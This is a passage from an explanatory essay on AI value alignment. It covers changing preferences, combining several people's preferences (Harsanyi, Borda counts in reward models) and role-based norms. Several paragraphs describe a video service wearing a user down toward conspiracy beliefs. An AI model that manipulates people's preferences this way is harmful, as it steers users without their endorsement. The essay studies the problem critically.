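Doing nothing isn't always best. In another example from the paper, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. The states, actions and rewards have exactly the same structure as in the video example. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the videos, but no rule that uses only this structure can treat the two cases differently. A designer could add facts, such as whether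 the videos are true, but would then have to decide which facts make a change in what someone wants acceptable.

Russell suggests that machines could learn people's preferences about how their preferences change. Before he saw any videos, the man might have said he was happy for a good argument to persuade him, but not for a feed to wear him down. This would help if the machine learned it before the videos changed his beliefs, since afterwards he might well approve of how he came to his new ones.

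In recent work on the same problem, Kanwal and Tran propose that alignment should regulate how AI systems affect people's preferences over time, with limits on manipulation and a preference for changes that people endorse on reflection. They note that public health already treats preferences shaped by addiction as legitimate targets for intervention, which supports helping the smoker quit. Their proposal still needs to define what counts as manipulation and whether people must endorse a change before or after it happens.

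*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system holding people strongly to their past preferences will become increasingly misaligned as culture and circumstances change.

### One cup and two people

If Alice and Bob both want the last cup of coffee, a robot that has inferred both wants correctly still can't satisfy both people. It needs an aggregation rule, which combines several people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes.

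Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the result. Each person's preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and so must the machine's. Everyone must share the same beliefs, and if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the machine must too. Its utility function then has to be

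U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where Uᵢ is the utility function of person i. These assumptions don't determine the weights w, or the units in which to measure each person's utility.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both Boltzmann-rational. Alice chooses coffee, tea and water as often as she did in the earlier example, and Bob has coffee on 58 mornings in 100, tea on 21 and water on 21. If β is 1 for both, the drinks are worth 3, 2 and 0 to Alice and 1, 0 and 0 to Bob. There is plenty of tea for whoever doesn't get the coffee, so the robot compares how much each would gain from having coffee instead of tea:

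| Assumption about units | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Who gets the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose equally carefully | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Alice chooses half as carefully as Bob | 2 | 1 | Alice |
| The gap between best and worst drink is equal for both | 0.33 | 1 | Bob |

All three rows fit the record equally well, because choices alone can't separate how strongly people want something from how carefully they choose. More mornings of data would make the probabilities more precise, but they wouldn't show whether Bob wants coffee more than Alice does.

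*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats this as a general problem of measurement. On its account, people's utilities are comparable exactly when they have a common unit, and the most widely studied ways of aggregating preferences about risky prospects differ only in the unit they implicitly use. Money is one possible unit, but if Bob offers three dollars for the cup and Alice offers two, he may be richer rather than want it more.

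Harsanyi was more hopeful, arguing that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much factual information we have about the individuals. If Bob has been up all night, most people would agree that he needs the coffee more. But his sleepless night isn't in the record of his choices, and the robot's designer still has to decide that need should count.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing for society with an equal chance of being any of its members, and argued that this person would maximise average utility. This is an attractive picture of impartiality, but the chooser must be able to compare being Alice without coffee with being Bob without it.

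Even with weights and units, adding up utilities can have odd results. Russell's slides list several:

- **Utility monsters.** Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 a being that gets far more utility from everything than anyone else does. A machine that maximises the sum would give it every cup.
- **Distant need.** A household robot that gives everyone in the world equal weight might leave Alice to make her own dinner and go to Somalia, where people need help more urgently.
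- **Different beliefs.** When people disagree about the future, each person's weight may have to change according to how well their predictions turn out. If Alice gave rain a probability of 0.8 and Bob gave it 0.2, and it rains, equal weights become four to one in her favour. Both could accept this in advance, because each expects to be right.

Both housemates also have a reason to exaggerate. If the robot gives the cup to whoever seems to want it more, Bob can gain by acting desperate whenever the robot is watching.

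Developers who train chatbots on human feedback already aggregate preferences, often without stating a rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled judgments of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the usual method amounts to a Borda count, in which an answer scores a point each time a rater ranks it above another. If three raters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A, then A scores 6, B scores 7 and C scores 2. B wins, although three of the five raters rank A first.

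The form of the reward model matters too. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that an optimally trained linear reward, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) recommends using social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, to make the assumptions behind such rules explicit. People can then argue about the assumptions, though they still have to choose between them.

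### Duties that come with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role instead of taking preferences as its target, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant. It would still infer what its user wants, but it would use this as information about how to help.

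They argue that developers already do something like this. Companies usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, and rarely which one they would want for themselves. Norms also allow for people who have no settled preference. Someone torn between two careers may find them impossible to compare, and a good assistant would help her explore both without pretending to know which is better. Another argument is political. People who will never agree on how to weigh everyone's wants may still agree on common rules.

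For the smoker, the answer then depends on the machine's job. A supermarket checkout can sell him cigarettes, while an app he installed to help him quit shouldn't order them for him. A general assistant might remind him of his plan and leave the decision to him. It should refuse to help the sadist hurt anyone, and might try to talk the envious neighbour out of flooding Alice's kitchen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that a good assistant lets its user's values change through exploration and reflection but doesn't manipulate them. A video service with similar norms could answer the man's searches without steering him towards conspiracies.

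These answers seem more sensible than those from any single rule about preferences, partly because they draw on moral judgments people have already made. Those judgments can be bad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and they want AI systems to follow norms people could agree on fairly. They leave open what makes an agreement fair. Where no agreement exists, they suggest using norms people would hypothetically agree on. A machine would then have to infer what people would accept in a negotiation that never took place, which is much like inferring what they would want if they were fully informed.

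Alice and Bob can at least negotiate. Suppose they agree to take the last cup on alternate days. The robot can follow this rule without knowing who wants coffee more, and neither gains anything by acting desperate. But if Bob comes home from a night shift on one of Alice's days, the robot will give her the cup even if she would hardly have missed it. They could agree on an exception for night shifts, and the robot could apply it using what it has learned about Bob's work.
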